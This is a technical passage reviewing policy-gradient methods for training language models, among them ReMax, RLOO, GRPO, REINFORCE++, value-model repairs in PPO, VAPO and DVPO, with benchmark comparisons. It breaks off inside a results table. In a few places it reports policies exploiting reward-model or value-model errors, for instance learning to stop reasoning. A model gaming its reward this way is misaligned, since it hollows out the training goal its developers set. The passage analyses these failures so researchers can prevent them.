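Li and colleagues tested ReMax with preference rewards in two experiments. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data (112,000 training examples), then trained copies of it with ReMax, PPO and DPO. ReMax reached about the same reward as PPO. On 805 prompts judged by GPT-4, ReMax's answers beat the fine-tuned model's 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for PPO and 68.3% for DPO. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the experiment is stronger evidence that ReMax matches PPO than that it outperforms it.

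In the other experiment, Li and colleagues trained a stronger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, using scores from an open 13-billion-parameter reward model. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 prompts from a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. With 40,000 prompts it fell to 92.80%, which they describe as over-optimisation. They didn't run PPO on this task, and said it might achieve similar results with more tuning and computation than they had the resources for. The experiment therefore shows that a method without a value model can improve a strong chat model, but not how PPO would have done.

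### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from a 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath by Shao and colleagues. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, give its advantage as

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and puts it into PPO's clipped objective.

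Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and they receive rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.90.

| Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| −0.5 | −1.67 | −1.25 | −1.39 |

The third column is the RLOO column times 3/4, which follows from the formula above with k = 4. The GRPO column is the third column divided by 0.90. For this one prompt, all three methods push the policy in the same direction and differ only in step size.

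Across prompts, the division does change the direction of the total update. Suppose a second prompt has rewards of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, a tenth as far apart as the first prompt's. Under RLOO its largest advantage is 0.167, and it has a tenth of the first prompt's influence. Under GRPO its advantages are again 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The two prompts therefore count equally, even though a reward model trained on preferences would predict that people choose the best response over the worst 92% of the time for the first prompt and only 56% of the time for the second.

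When rewards are verifiable and either 0 or 1, and a share p of the group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is largest when half the responses succeed. Dividing by it gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. For example, the division increases the weight of a prompt with one success in eight by a factor of about 1.5 relative to a prompt with four in eight.

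Hu and colleagues give three objections to dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. They prove that this gives a biased estimate of the true advantage, because each response's reward also affects the standard deviation. They say that the advantage "explodes" when the group's rewards are nearly equal. They also argue that the policy learns to beat its other answers to the same prompt rather than to score well overall.

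The proof is correct, but it treats any rescaling as bias, when only rescaling that differs from prompt to prompt matters. "Explodes" is too strong, since no standardised value in a group of k can exceed √(k−1), or 1.73 for four responses. But GRPO can turn trivial differences in reward into full-sized updates, and with a noisy reward model those differences may be mostly error.

Their alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the division affects only the step size. They offer two versions:

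- REINFORCE++ can use as little as one response per prompt. It subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation.
- REINFORCE++ with baseline uses several responses per prompt. It subtracts the group's mean, then standardises over the whole batch, which they expect to contain 1,024 or more responses.

Both versions of REINFORCE++ keep PPO's clipped objective. Hu and colleagues describe REINFORCE++ with baseline as PPO with λ = 1 and no value model, so its results, like GRPO's, are evidence about value models, not about clipping.

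When REINFORCE++ samples one response per prompt, its baseline doesn't depend on the prompt. If Li and colleagues are right, this should leave much of the noise in place, but Hu and colleagues found little sign of harm. They trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 prompts with a preference reward and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. ReMax scored 45.1. One possible explanation is that a batch with one response per prompt covers more prompts, which makes up for the worse baseline. The experiment can't confirm this, because the methods also differ in other ways.

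Hu and colleagues also report that GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly in this experiment, while REINFORCE++'s KL divergence stayed much lower. They read this as GRPO exploiting the reward model. That reading fits the concern that GRPO amplifies small differences in reward, but the two methods' final scores were almost the same.

Their results with verifiable rewards favour batch normalisation more clearly. In an extreme test designed to provoke overfitting, they trained on only 30 competition problems. GRPO learned to solve 95.0% of them but none of the following year's problems in one attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71.0% of the training problems and 2.5% of the new ones. In a more realistic test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.10% across five benchmarks, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and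 21.85% for PPO, but it also used a different KL term from GRPO, so the gap may not come from the normalisation. Khatri and colleagues (2025) compared the two normalisations directly in a larger experiment, and Hu and colleagues quote the finding that the batch version was only "slightly superior".

| Method | What it subtracts | What it divides by | Responses per prompt | Where the KL penalty goes |
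|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with moving average | Mean of past rewards | Nothing | 1 | Reward |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | Nothing | 2 or more | Reward |
| ReMax | Greedy response's reward | Nothing | 1, plus the greedy one | Reward |
| GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | 2 or more | Loss |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | 1 or more | Reward |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Group mean | Batch standard deviation | 2 or more | Loss |

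### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

In PPO and RLOO, the KL penalty is part of the reward. According to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation, no gradient passes through the penalty. It affects training only by lowering some responses' rewards more than others'. GRPO instead computes advantages from the score alone and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term with its own gradient.

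The placement changes how the penalty interacts with normalisation. Suppose that s is the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Roughly, GRPO follows the gradient

(1/s) ∇E[r] − β ∇KL = (1/s) ( ∇E[r] − β s ∇KL )

so in units of the original reward the penalty coefficient is βs rather than β. In the example above, the prompt with widely spread rewards has s = 0.90 and the other has s = 0.09. The penalty is ten times weaker, relative to the reward, on the prompt where the reward model can barely tell the responses apart. If the penalty is in the reward, the division scales both together and the balance within a prompt stays the same.

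Putting the KL penalty in the reward instead of the loss can also change which penalties count against a token. When the penalty is in the reward, as in REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt, a token's advantage includes the KL penalties for that token and all later ones. A token that leads the policy into strange text is therefore penalized for some of the divergence that follows. A token-by-token loss term penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model.

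A penalty in the loss also requires care with the formula. The obvious choice is the log ratio itself, log(π/π_ref), but Hu and colleagues point out that it has no restraining effect. The reference model is constant, so the gradient is just ∇log π, which averages zero whatever the reference model is. They use half the squared log ratio, whose gradient is

log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π

This is the correct gradient of the KL divergence when the responses come from the current policy. GRPO uses π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π). Its gradient is

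(1 − π_ref/π) × ∇log π

The two multipliers nearly agree while the policy is close to the reference model and come apart further away.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Multiplier with the squared log ratio | Multiplier with GRPO's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.61 | −99 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Hu and colleagues worry about the top row, where a rare token can produce a very large gradient. The bottom row also matters for preference training, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model makes certain phrases far more probable than they were. GRPO's multiplier for those phrases never exceeds 1, no matter how much their probability rises.

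### Memory and time

The usual accounting allows 16 bytes of memory for each parameter under training. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a high-precision copy of the weight takes 4, and the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser take 8. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. For models of 7 billion parameters this gives:

| Model | PPO | Without a value model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 112 GB |
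| Value model (trained) | 112 GB | – |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB |

Dropping the value model saves 44% of the memory, not counting activations (the intermediate results that a network stores during training). With verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, training needs neither the frozen reward model nor the frozen reference model, and the same count is 224 GB with a value model and 112 GB without one.

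Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. The value model and everything needed to train it took up 46% of the GPU memory. On four 80 GB GPUs, PPO ran only if they moved the optimiser's data off the GPUs, which slows training. ReMax ran without this step.

In the ReMax paper's experiments, one pass over 33,000 samples took 1.8 hours with ReMax and 2.9 hours with PPO, so ReMax was 1.6 times as fast. Part of the speedup came from ReMax not having to move the optimiser's data off the GPU. When both methods had to do so, ReMax took 2.0 hours and was 1.45 times as fast. The relevant figure depends on whether the available GPUs are large enough for PPO.

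Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which introduced RLOO to TRL, the company's open library for training language models, reports larger savings. On the Reddit summarisation task, with Pythia models and a preference reward, RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO. It ran twice as fast with 1 billion parameters and up to three times as fast with 6.9 billion. Removing one of two equally large trained models saves at most half of the memory they occupy. Any further saving must come from activations or from differences between the two programs, so it may not carry over to other implementations.

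In exchange, the sampled baselines need extra responses. Li and colleagues write the time for one round of training as

PPO: t_gen + 2 t_train

ReMax: 2 t_gen + t_train

where t_gen is the time to generate the responses and t_train the time to update one model. ReMax is faster if generating takes less time than updating. That was true of their 512-token samples: generation took 4.7 seconds of a PPO round and the updates took 24.6. For long reasoning answers, generation can be the slower part. If it took three times as long as an update, a ReMax round would take 7 units of time and a PPO round 5.

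RLOO and GRPO avoid that waste, because every response they generate also contributes to the gradient. But they cover fewer prompts. For a fixed number of responses, doubling k halves the number of prompts, which doubles the part of the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. Beyond a few responses per prompt, this added noise can outweigh the benefit of a slightly better baseline. Neither method can be used when the program can get only one scored response for each prompt, as when the feedback comes from live users.

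Treating the response as one action caused a practical problem in Hugging Face's implementation, which reuses PPO's clipped loss for RLOO. In bf16, a low-precision number format, the program that generates text and the program that trains on it assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These discrepancies rarely matter in PPO, whose ratio covers one token, but they accumulate in RLOO, whose ratio covers the whole response. Clipping removed the gradient from about 3% of the data with PPO and from 20–40% with RLOO, even though the policy had hardly changed. Plain REINFORCE has no such ratio, so it avoids this problem but can't correct for reusing a batch.

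### Who uses these methods

Lambert says REINFORCE-style methods are appealing because they are simple and need fewer GPUs. The GPU savings matter most to groups with little hardware. Open-source libraries soon offered several of the methods. The *REINFORCE++* experiments used one of these libraries, OpenRLHF, and Hugging Face still includes RLOO in its TRL library.

Hugging Face's examples of RLOO show how its main use has shifted. In 2024 the company demonstrated it on summaries scored by a reward model. In the first example in the current documentation, a small Qwen model is trained on mathematics problems and rewarded for correct answers, although RLOO still works with a reward model.

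Most published uses of these methods in 2025 and 2026 are also in reasoning, with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Hu and colleagues list three later projects from that year that adopted or tested batch normalisation without a value model. The largest was by Khatri and colleagues, whose experiments used up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Liu, Liu and colleagues combined batch normalisation with a loss that weights tokens equally and found training more stable than with GRPO's normalisation. Another group cut off long answers to teach the model to be brief, and found that training stayed stable with batch normalisation while accuracy declined with GRPO's normalisation.

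Researchers still use ReMax for comparison. *SPPO* (2026), which proposes a version of PPO that works on whole responses, includes ReMax runs on reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's run allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens and had no KL term in the loss.

The public evidence that these methods have been adopted for preference training consists mainly of libraries and research experiments like those of Ahmadian et al., Li et al. and Hu et al. Even wide adoption would be weak evidence that the methods produce better models, because a method that halves memory use would spread even if it only matched PPO, and might spread if it were slightly worse.

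## The case for keeping the value model and training it better

Some researchers accept that PPO's value model often does more harm than good on language models, but blame the way it is trained. They argue that the usual value model starts with bad predictions and learns from a distorted target, and that one value of λ can't suit both the policy and the value model. They would fix these faults rather than replace the value model with the average reward of a group of responses, which can't change as a response unfolds. Most of their experiments use verifiable rewards, usually on mathematics problems with long answers. The main exception is a method that pretrains a value model for preference training.

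### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to solve competition problems by writing out a long chain of thought (CoT) before the answer. An automatic check of the final answer gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and there was no KL penalty. With λ = 0.95 and a value model copied from a reward model, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward did not depend on length, so they looked for the cause in the advantages and found that tokens near the beginning of a response were getting systematically higher ones.

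Yuan and colleagues trace the shorter responses to the value model's starting point. A reward model used as a value model gives low values to the early part of a response, as in the summarisation example of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues. Its predictions rise as the response nears completion, regardless of quality, and GAE credits each rise to the latest token. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, the advantage of a token far from the end is about 0.2 too high. The error is smaller for tokens close to the end because fewer rises follow them. Yuan and colleagues don't derive the link between this bias and shorter responses step by step. Their best evidence is that the shortening disappeared once they gave the value model a better start.

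Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models to write short summaries using a preference reward, and PPO still worked in most of their runs, so a poorly initialized value model may matter mainly when responses are long.

The other fault is in the value model's training target. When the target is the old prediction plus the advantage, the final reward counts for less in it the further a token is from the end of the response, just as it does in the advantage. With λ = 0.95, the value model then learns its early predictions in a long response almost entirely from its own later ones, which also started out inaccurate. The 2015 GAE paper found that the choice of target made no difference, but it tested tasks such as simulated walking, where reward arrived throughout the episode.

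### Pretraining the value model

Training the value model before the policy fixes the value model's poor initial state. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the value model to predict each response's final reward from every position in it. They set λ = 1 for this step, so the training target was the observed return.

During pretraining, the value model's loss fell quickly at first, which the researchers interpret as its predictions reaching the right range. The loss then fell slowly as the model learned which tokens made success more likely. The amount of pretraining affected the policy's accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suggest that the value model may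 have overfitted in the longest pretraining run.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper also from ByteDance, gives a cleaner test of value pretraining. VAPO is PPO with seven changes, including this one. With a verifiable reward, full VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME problems, and VAPO without value pretraining scored 11.

### Separate λ for the policy and the value model

To stop the final reward from fading, Yuan and colleagues gave the two networks different settings:

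value model: λ = 1, so its target is the observed return

policy: λ below 1, so its advantages still bootstrap

They reason that a network learning by regression tolerates noisy targets better than a policy tolerates noisy advantages. They cite Ahmadian and colleagues and agree that avoiding bias matters more than reducing noise when the only reward comes at the end, but they apply this only to the value model. For the policy, they kept bootstrapping and tested how much was useful while holding the value model's λ at 1.

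| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Bootstrapping improved the result by about 12 points here. This is direct evidence against the premise that it adds bias for almost no gain, at least for long mathematics answers with a verifiable reward and a pretrained value model.

With the same limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO reached 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and the repaired PPO 41.9%. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the limit, GRPO reached 38.9% and the repaired PPO 48.8%. The improvement they advertise, "from 5.6 to 49.0", compares ordinary PPO at the shorter limit with repaired PPO at the longer one. They do not state the batch size.

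They also list a score of 29.4% for pretraining without separate settings. Three of that version's four benchmark scores are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for both networks, so it was probably the same run. If so, their tables don't show what pretraining achieves when both networks use λ = 0.95. The *VAPO* experiments come closer to testing this. The score fell from 60 to 33 without separate settings, and Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to the fading of the final reward.

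Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that training the value model with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient. The proof holds for the prediction that PPO subtracts as a baseline, but when the policy's λ is below 1, errors in later predictions still bias the gradient. Using separate λ values makes the value model more accurate, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

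### Matching λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ of 0.95 spreads credit over roughly 20 tokens, because the weights 1 + λ + λ² + … add up to 1/(1 − λ) = 20. That is a large part of a summary and a tiny part of an 8,000-token proof. VAPO instead makes the sum proportional to the response's length l:

1/(1 − λ) = αl, and therefore λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, the value in the *VAPO* experiments, the sum is 5% of the response's length.

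| Response length in tokens | λ for the policy | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 8,000 | 0.9975 | 400 |

This formula doesn't bring the final reward back to the early tokens. The reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about e^(−1/α), which for α = 0.05 is two in a billion at any length. The early tokens' advantages in VAPO therefore depend completely on the value model's predictions, and the formula can only help if the other repairs have made those predictions good. The same α would also be unsuitable for short responses, since a 48-token summary would get λ = 0.58, and λ would be negative below 20 tokens. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, calls for adaptive rules derived to be optimal.

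Yue and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. In each round, they generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and they used a batch size of 512 for each update. They compared VAPO with DAPO, a GRPO-style method without a value model, and removed VAPO's changes one at a time.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| without value pretraining | 11 |
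| without separate λ | 33 |
| without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| without several responses per prompt | 55 |

Removing the three changes to the value model and λ causes the three largest drops, and removing any one of them puts VAPO below DAPO. But part of VAPO's ten-point lead comes from an extra imitation loss, which DAPO doesn't use and which is unrelated to value models. Without that loss, the lead is four points. The exam has only 30 problems, so ten points correspond to three problems, although three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61.

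The last row of the table weakens the argument that PPO benefits from covering more prompts with one response each. VAPO did better with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts than with one response to each of 8,192 prompts.

Other researchers keep the value model without bootstrapping from it. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project that trained reasoning models with PPO and verifiable rewards, used the observed return, which amounts to λ = 1. Yue and colleagues say that it only matched GRPO and DAPO, but they were presenting a rival method. In *Start Classifying* (2026), which also uses verifiable rewards, λ = 1 worked best for the policy, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues found. This may be partly because the responses in its mathematics training were at most 3,072 tokens long. Results with λ = 1 can support using a learned baseline but not bootstrapping.

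### When a learned baseline adds noise

With λ = 1, an inaccurate value model can't bias the gradient, but it can make it noisier. A standard measure of this is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

G is the observed return and V is the prediction. A perfect value model scores 1. One that always predicts the average scores 0, because subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged. A score below zero means that subtracting the prediction leaves more variance than subtracting the average would, so the learned baseline adds noise. EVPO, a 2026 method, uses this score to test whether a value model is helping.

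Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured the value model's explained variance while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with PPO, λ = 1 and a verifiable reward. It was −32 at the start, which means that subtracting the value model's predictions from the rewards multiplied their variance by 33. After 800 steps it was about 0.55. A PPO run that updates the policy from the first step therefore begins with a baseline far worse than none, which is a good reason to pretrain the value model.

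A value model can have an explained variance above zero and still be a worse baseline than RLOO's, which requires no value model. Explained variance compares the model with the average reward over all prompts, while RLOO and GRPO use an average for each prompt. Suppose that half of the variance in rewards comes from differences between prompts. RLOO with four responses per prompt then leaves 0.5 × 4/3 = 0.67 of the variance, which corresponds to an explained variance of 0.33, so a value model at 0.2 would be a worse baseline.

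Li, Li and colleagues also question whether the value model caused the instability that others had seen. Their own early runs took 2 to 16 gradient steps on each batch of 256 to 1,024 responses. In some runs the policy's choices became almost deterministic, and in others they became steadily more random. Both problems receded when they took a single gradient step on each batch of 1,024. The same change stabilised runs in which the value model was frozen, so joint training of the two networks can't have been the problem in those runs. These results show that too many updates per batch can destabilise PPO. They don't rule out the fading reward that Yuan and colleagues diagnosed as another cause, because the runs used λ = 1, which avoids it.

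### Changing what the value model predicts and what it can see

*Start Classifying* replaces the value model's usual squared-error regression with classification and leaves the policy update unchanged. The value model assigns a probability to each of 101 bins covering the range from −0.1 to 1.1. Its training target is a narrow bell curve around the return, and the mean of its predicted distribution is used as V.

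The ordinary PPO in this comparison already had several of VAPO's improvements, including value pretraining. Rewards came from checking the final answer, plus a bonus for using tools in the tool task. Each round of training used 512 prompts with 16 responses each and a mini-batch size of 32 for mathematics; 128 prompts with 16 responses each and a mini-batch size of 32 for mathematics with a code tool; and 512 prompts with 5 responses each and a mini-batch size of 256 for search.

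| Task and model | DAPO | PPO | PPO with a categorical value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.00 | 15.88 | 18.74 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | – | 15.33 | 17.18 |
| Mathematics with a code tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.35 | 37.45 | 39.15 |
| Questions with a search engine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.60 | 44.91 | 47.13 |

Even with value pretraining, ordinary PPO only matched DAPO on plain mathematics. It outperformed DAPO when the model could use tools or search, where a baseline that changes during the response should help more.

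According to *Start Classifying*, squared-error training made the value model too optimistic about responses that were likely to fail. On AIME 2024 problems, the average advantage was +0.23 for a correct response and −0.60 for a wrong one, so the policy got a weak signal from its successes. With the categorical value model, the averages were +0.46 and −0.47. Because λ was 1, the imbalance can't have biased the expected gradient. Any benefit from correcting it must come from lower noise or from how the advantages interact with normalisation and clipping. The gain also depends on the shape of the training target. With a single target bin instead of a bell curve, the average score on plain mathematics was 14.86, lower than ordinary PPO's, and with a wider bell curve it was 16.48.

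Another way to improve the predictions is to give the value model information that the policy doesn't have, such as the reference answer. The value model can then detect that a solution is heading for the wrong result before the policy commits to it. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used such a value model for mathematics in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They state that the baseline stays unbiased as long as the hidden information is independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A reference answer written in advance meets this condition, but the sampled response's own final answer doesn't, because it depends on that token. Preference training usually has no single correct answer, so this method is harder to apply there.

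### Pretraining a value model on preference data

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, apply value pretraining to preference rewards. Their method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), trains a value model before reinforcement learning begins and then freezes it. During policy training, the frozen model replaces both the reward model and PPO's own value model.

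The training data come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several models' responses to each prompt carry numerical quality scores. The value model Q reads the prompt, the text so far and the next token y_t. It also reads a sample τ of the policy's answers to other questions, which is meant to tell it how this policy tends to write. It learns by reducing

( r_t + Q(τ, s_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) − Q(τ, s_t, y_t) )²

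where r_t is zero until the last token, which receives the response's score. Each prediction thus learns from the next one. Yuan and colleagues made the opposite choice and trained every prediction on the final reward. When policy training starts, the frozen model's output for a token becomes that token's advantage in PPO's clipped objective.

Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that the reward model can be dropped because it contains no information beyond its preference data, so a value model trained on the same data has just as much. They prove that the two approaches give nearly the same policy gradient if both give accurate values. But the value of an unfinished response depends on how the current policy would finish it, and that changes during training. PPO's value model is trained on fresh responses, which reflect the change. The frozen value model gets information about the change only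 through the sample τ, so it may not be as accurate as the proof assumes.

The experiments used two small Llama base models after fine-tuning, and two models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The scores below come from two chat benchmarks that use a language model as judge.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | PPO | GRPO | ReMax | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
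| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 20.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
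| | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 42.6 |

DVPO has the best score in every row, though it is practically tied with PPO on the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. ReMax's Mistral scores come from earlier published work or a released model and may reflect a different set-up.

The batch size was only 8, compared with 512 in Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, and training made four passes over each batch. Xu and colleagues had already found that PPO can suffer from small batches. Eight responses at a time give a value model that learns during training little to learn from, while a pretrained one doesn't have this problem. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining can make value-based training work under poor conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how DVPO would compare with PPO at a normal batch size.

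Huang, Wang and colleagues also tested how often each value model gave the better of two UltraFeedback responses the higher value. With Llama-3-8B, the pretrained value model did so 68.1% of the time and PPO's final value model did so 60.6% of the time. On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. The test favours the pretrained model because it learned from many models' responses, whereas PPO's value model learned to predict the results of a single policy.

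DVPO also avoids most of the extra memory and time that a value model requires. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, DVPO used 60 GB of memory per GPU, PPO used 79 GB, and GRPO used 64 GB. A training step took 48 seconds with DVPO, 70 with PPO, and 58 with GRPO, which generated five responses to each prompt.

The main risk is that the policy may learn to exploit the errors of the fixed value model it trains against. Li, Li and colleagues had this problem when they froze their mathematics value model and used its final prediction as the reward. Among responses to the same problem with the same result, the model gave longer ones lower predictions, and a policy trained on the raw prediction stopped reasoning. After they corrected for length and reduced the reward to 0 or 1, the policy matched one trained by PPO with real answer checks. Preference training has no answer checks to calibrate against.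 Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest refreshing the value model with new preference data from time to time, much as Ziegler and colleagues refreshed their reward model.

*VRPO* (2026) argues for keeping the value model because it can learn to ignore errors in the reward, which is particularly useful with preference rewards because they are noisy. The method trains it to do this by adding losses and limiting how much information it can pass on. It outperformed PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions, with rewards from models as well as from rules.

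### Single batch sizes and narrow tasks

Wei and colleagues object that comparisons favouring value models usually cover one batch size and few kinds of task. Their examples are VAPO, which used a batch size of 512, and SAO, a method for training agents on a single response per prompt, which used 128. Both comparisons were in mathematics and programming. A larger batch reduces noise but not bias. GRPO's gradient is noisier than PPO's but doesn't contain a value model's errors, so GRPO may gain more from a larger batch.

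The objection doesn't affect the evidence that the repairs improve PPO. When Yue and colleagues removed value pretraining, the policy fell back to solving about one problem in ten, and GRPO's performance at another batch size doesn't change that result. But the objection weakens the broader claim in *VAPO* that methods with a value model have a higher ceiling, because a ten-point lead over DAPO at one batch size can't establish a ceiling. Wei and colleagues gave their own value models most of these repairs and still found that PPO's lead over GRPO generally shrank or disappeared as batches grew.

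The narrow range of tasks is also a weakness. Yuan and colleagues trained mostly on mathematics, where their repaired PPO beat GRPO by ten points with the longer limit. The two methods scored within a point of each other on graduate-level science questions (48.8% for PPO and 49.4% for GRPO) and programming problems (12.8% and 12.6%). *Start Classifying* adds tool use and search, but all the experiments above with verifiable rewards and detailed scores used Qwen models. Huang, Wang and colleagues used other models and preference rewards, but only with a batch size of 8, where a method with a less noisy gradient has its greatest advantage.

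## What direct comparisons on human preference data show

Few published experiments train the same language model with both PPO and a REINFORCE-style method on the same preference reward. REINFORCE-style methods do better in most of these comparisons, in one case by 32 percentage points. A gap that large may mean REINFORCE suits the task better or the PPO run went wrong, so the settings and side measurements matter as much as the final scores. All results in this section come from a preference reward unless noted otherwise.

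### The original comparison

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods in three settings. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. They also trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset. Within each setting, all methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and those that need a reward model shared one.

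GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with responses from the dataset, which were human-written summaries for TL;DR and the responses people had preferred for HH. The scores below come from the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the test prompts. Besides the reinforcement learning methods, the comparison included DPO and RAFT, which samples several responses to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward.

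| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 responses per prompt | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
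| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO came last in both dialogue settings and second to last on summaries. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of three or four points between two methods could be chance. Variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report, adds to the uncertainty. On HH with Pythia, RLOO did 3.9 points better with two responses per prompt than with four, an unexpected result that gives some idea of the noise.

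RLOO's lead over PPO comes partly from sampling more responses. Ahmadian and colleagues matched the methods by number of training steps, so RLOO with four responses per prompt trained on four times as many responses as PPO, assuming that PPO drew one per prompt. They count samples the same way when they point out that RLOO with two responses per prompt uses half as many as RAFT with four.

Plain REINFORCE is therefore the fairer comparison with PPO, since both use one response per prompt. It beat PPO by 3.1 points on TL;DR, 8.7 on HH with Pythia and 23.3 on HH with Llama, while RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1. RLOO's larger leads come from some mixture of the extra responses and its better baseline. REINFORCE's lead on TL;DR is small enough that it could be due to chance.

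Vanilla policy gradient also beat PPO, by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 3.2 to 20.3, which doesn't match its table.) Vanilla policy gradient trains a value model just as PPO does, so most of REINFORCE's lead must come from something in the PPO runs other than the value model.

### What PPO's answers looked like

Ahmadian and colleagues also measured the length and variety of the Llama models' responses on HH. The table lists the methods by response length, shortest first.

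| Method | Average length in tokens | Win rate | Perplexity | Diversity, single tokens | Diversity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0 | 40.4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
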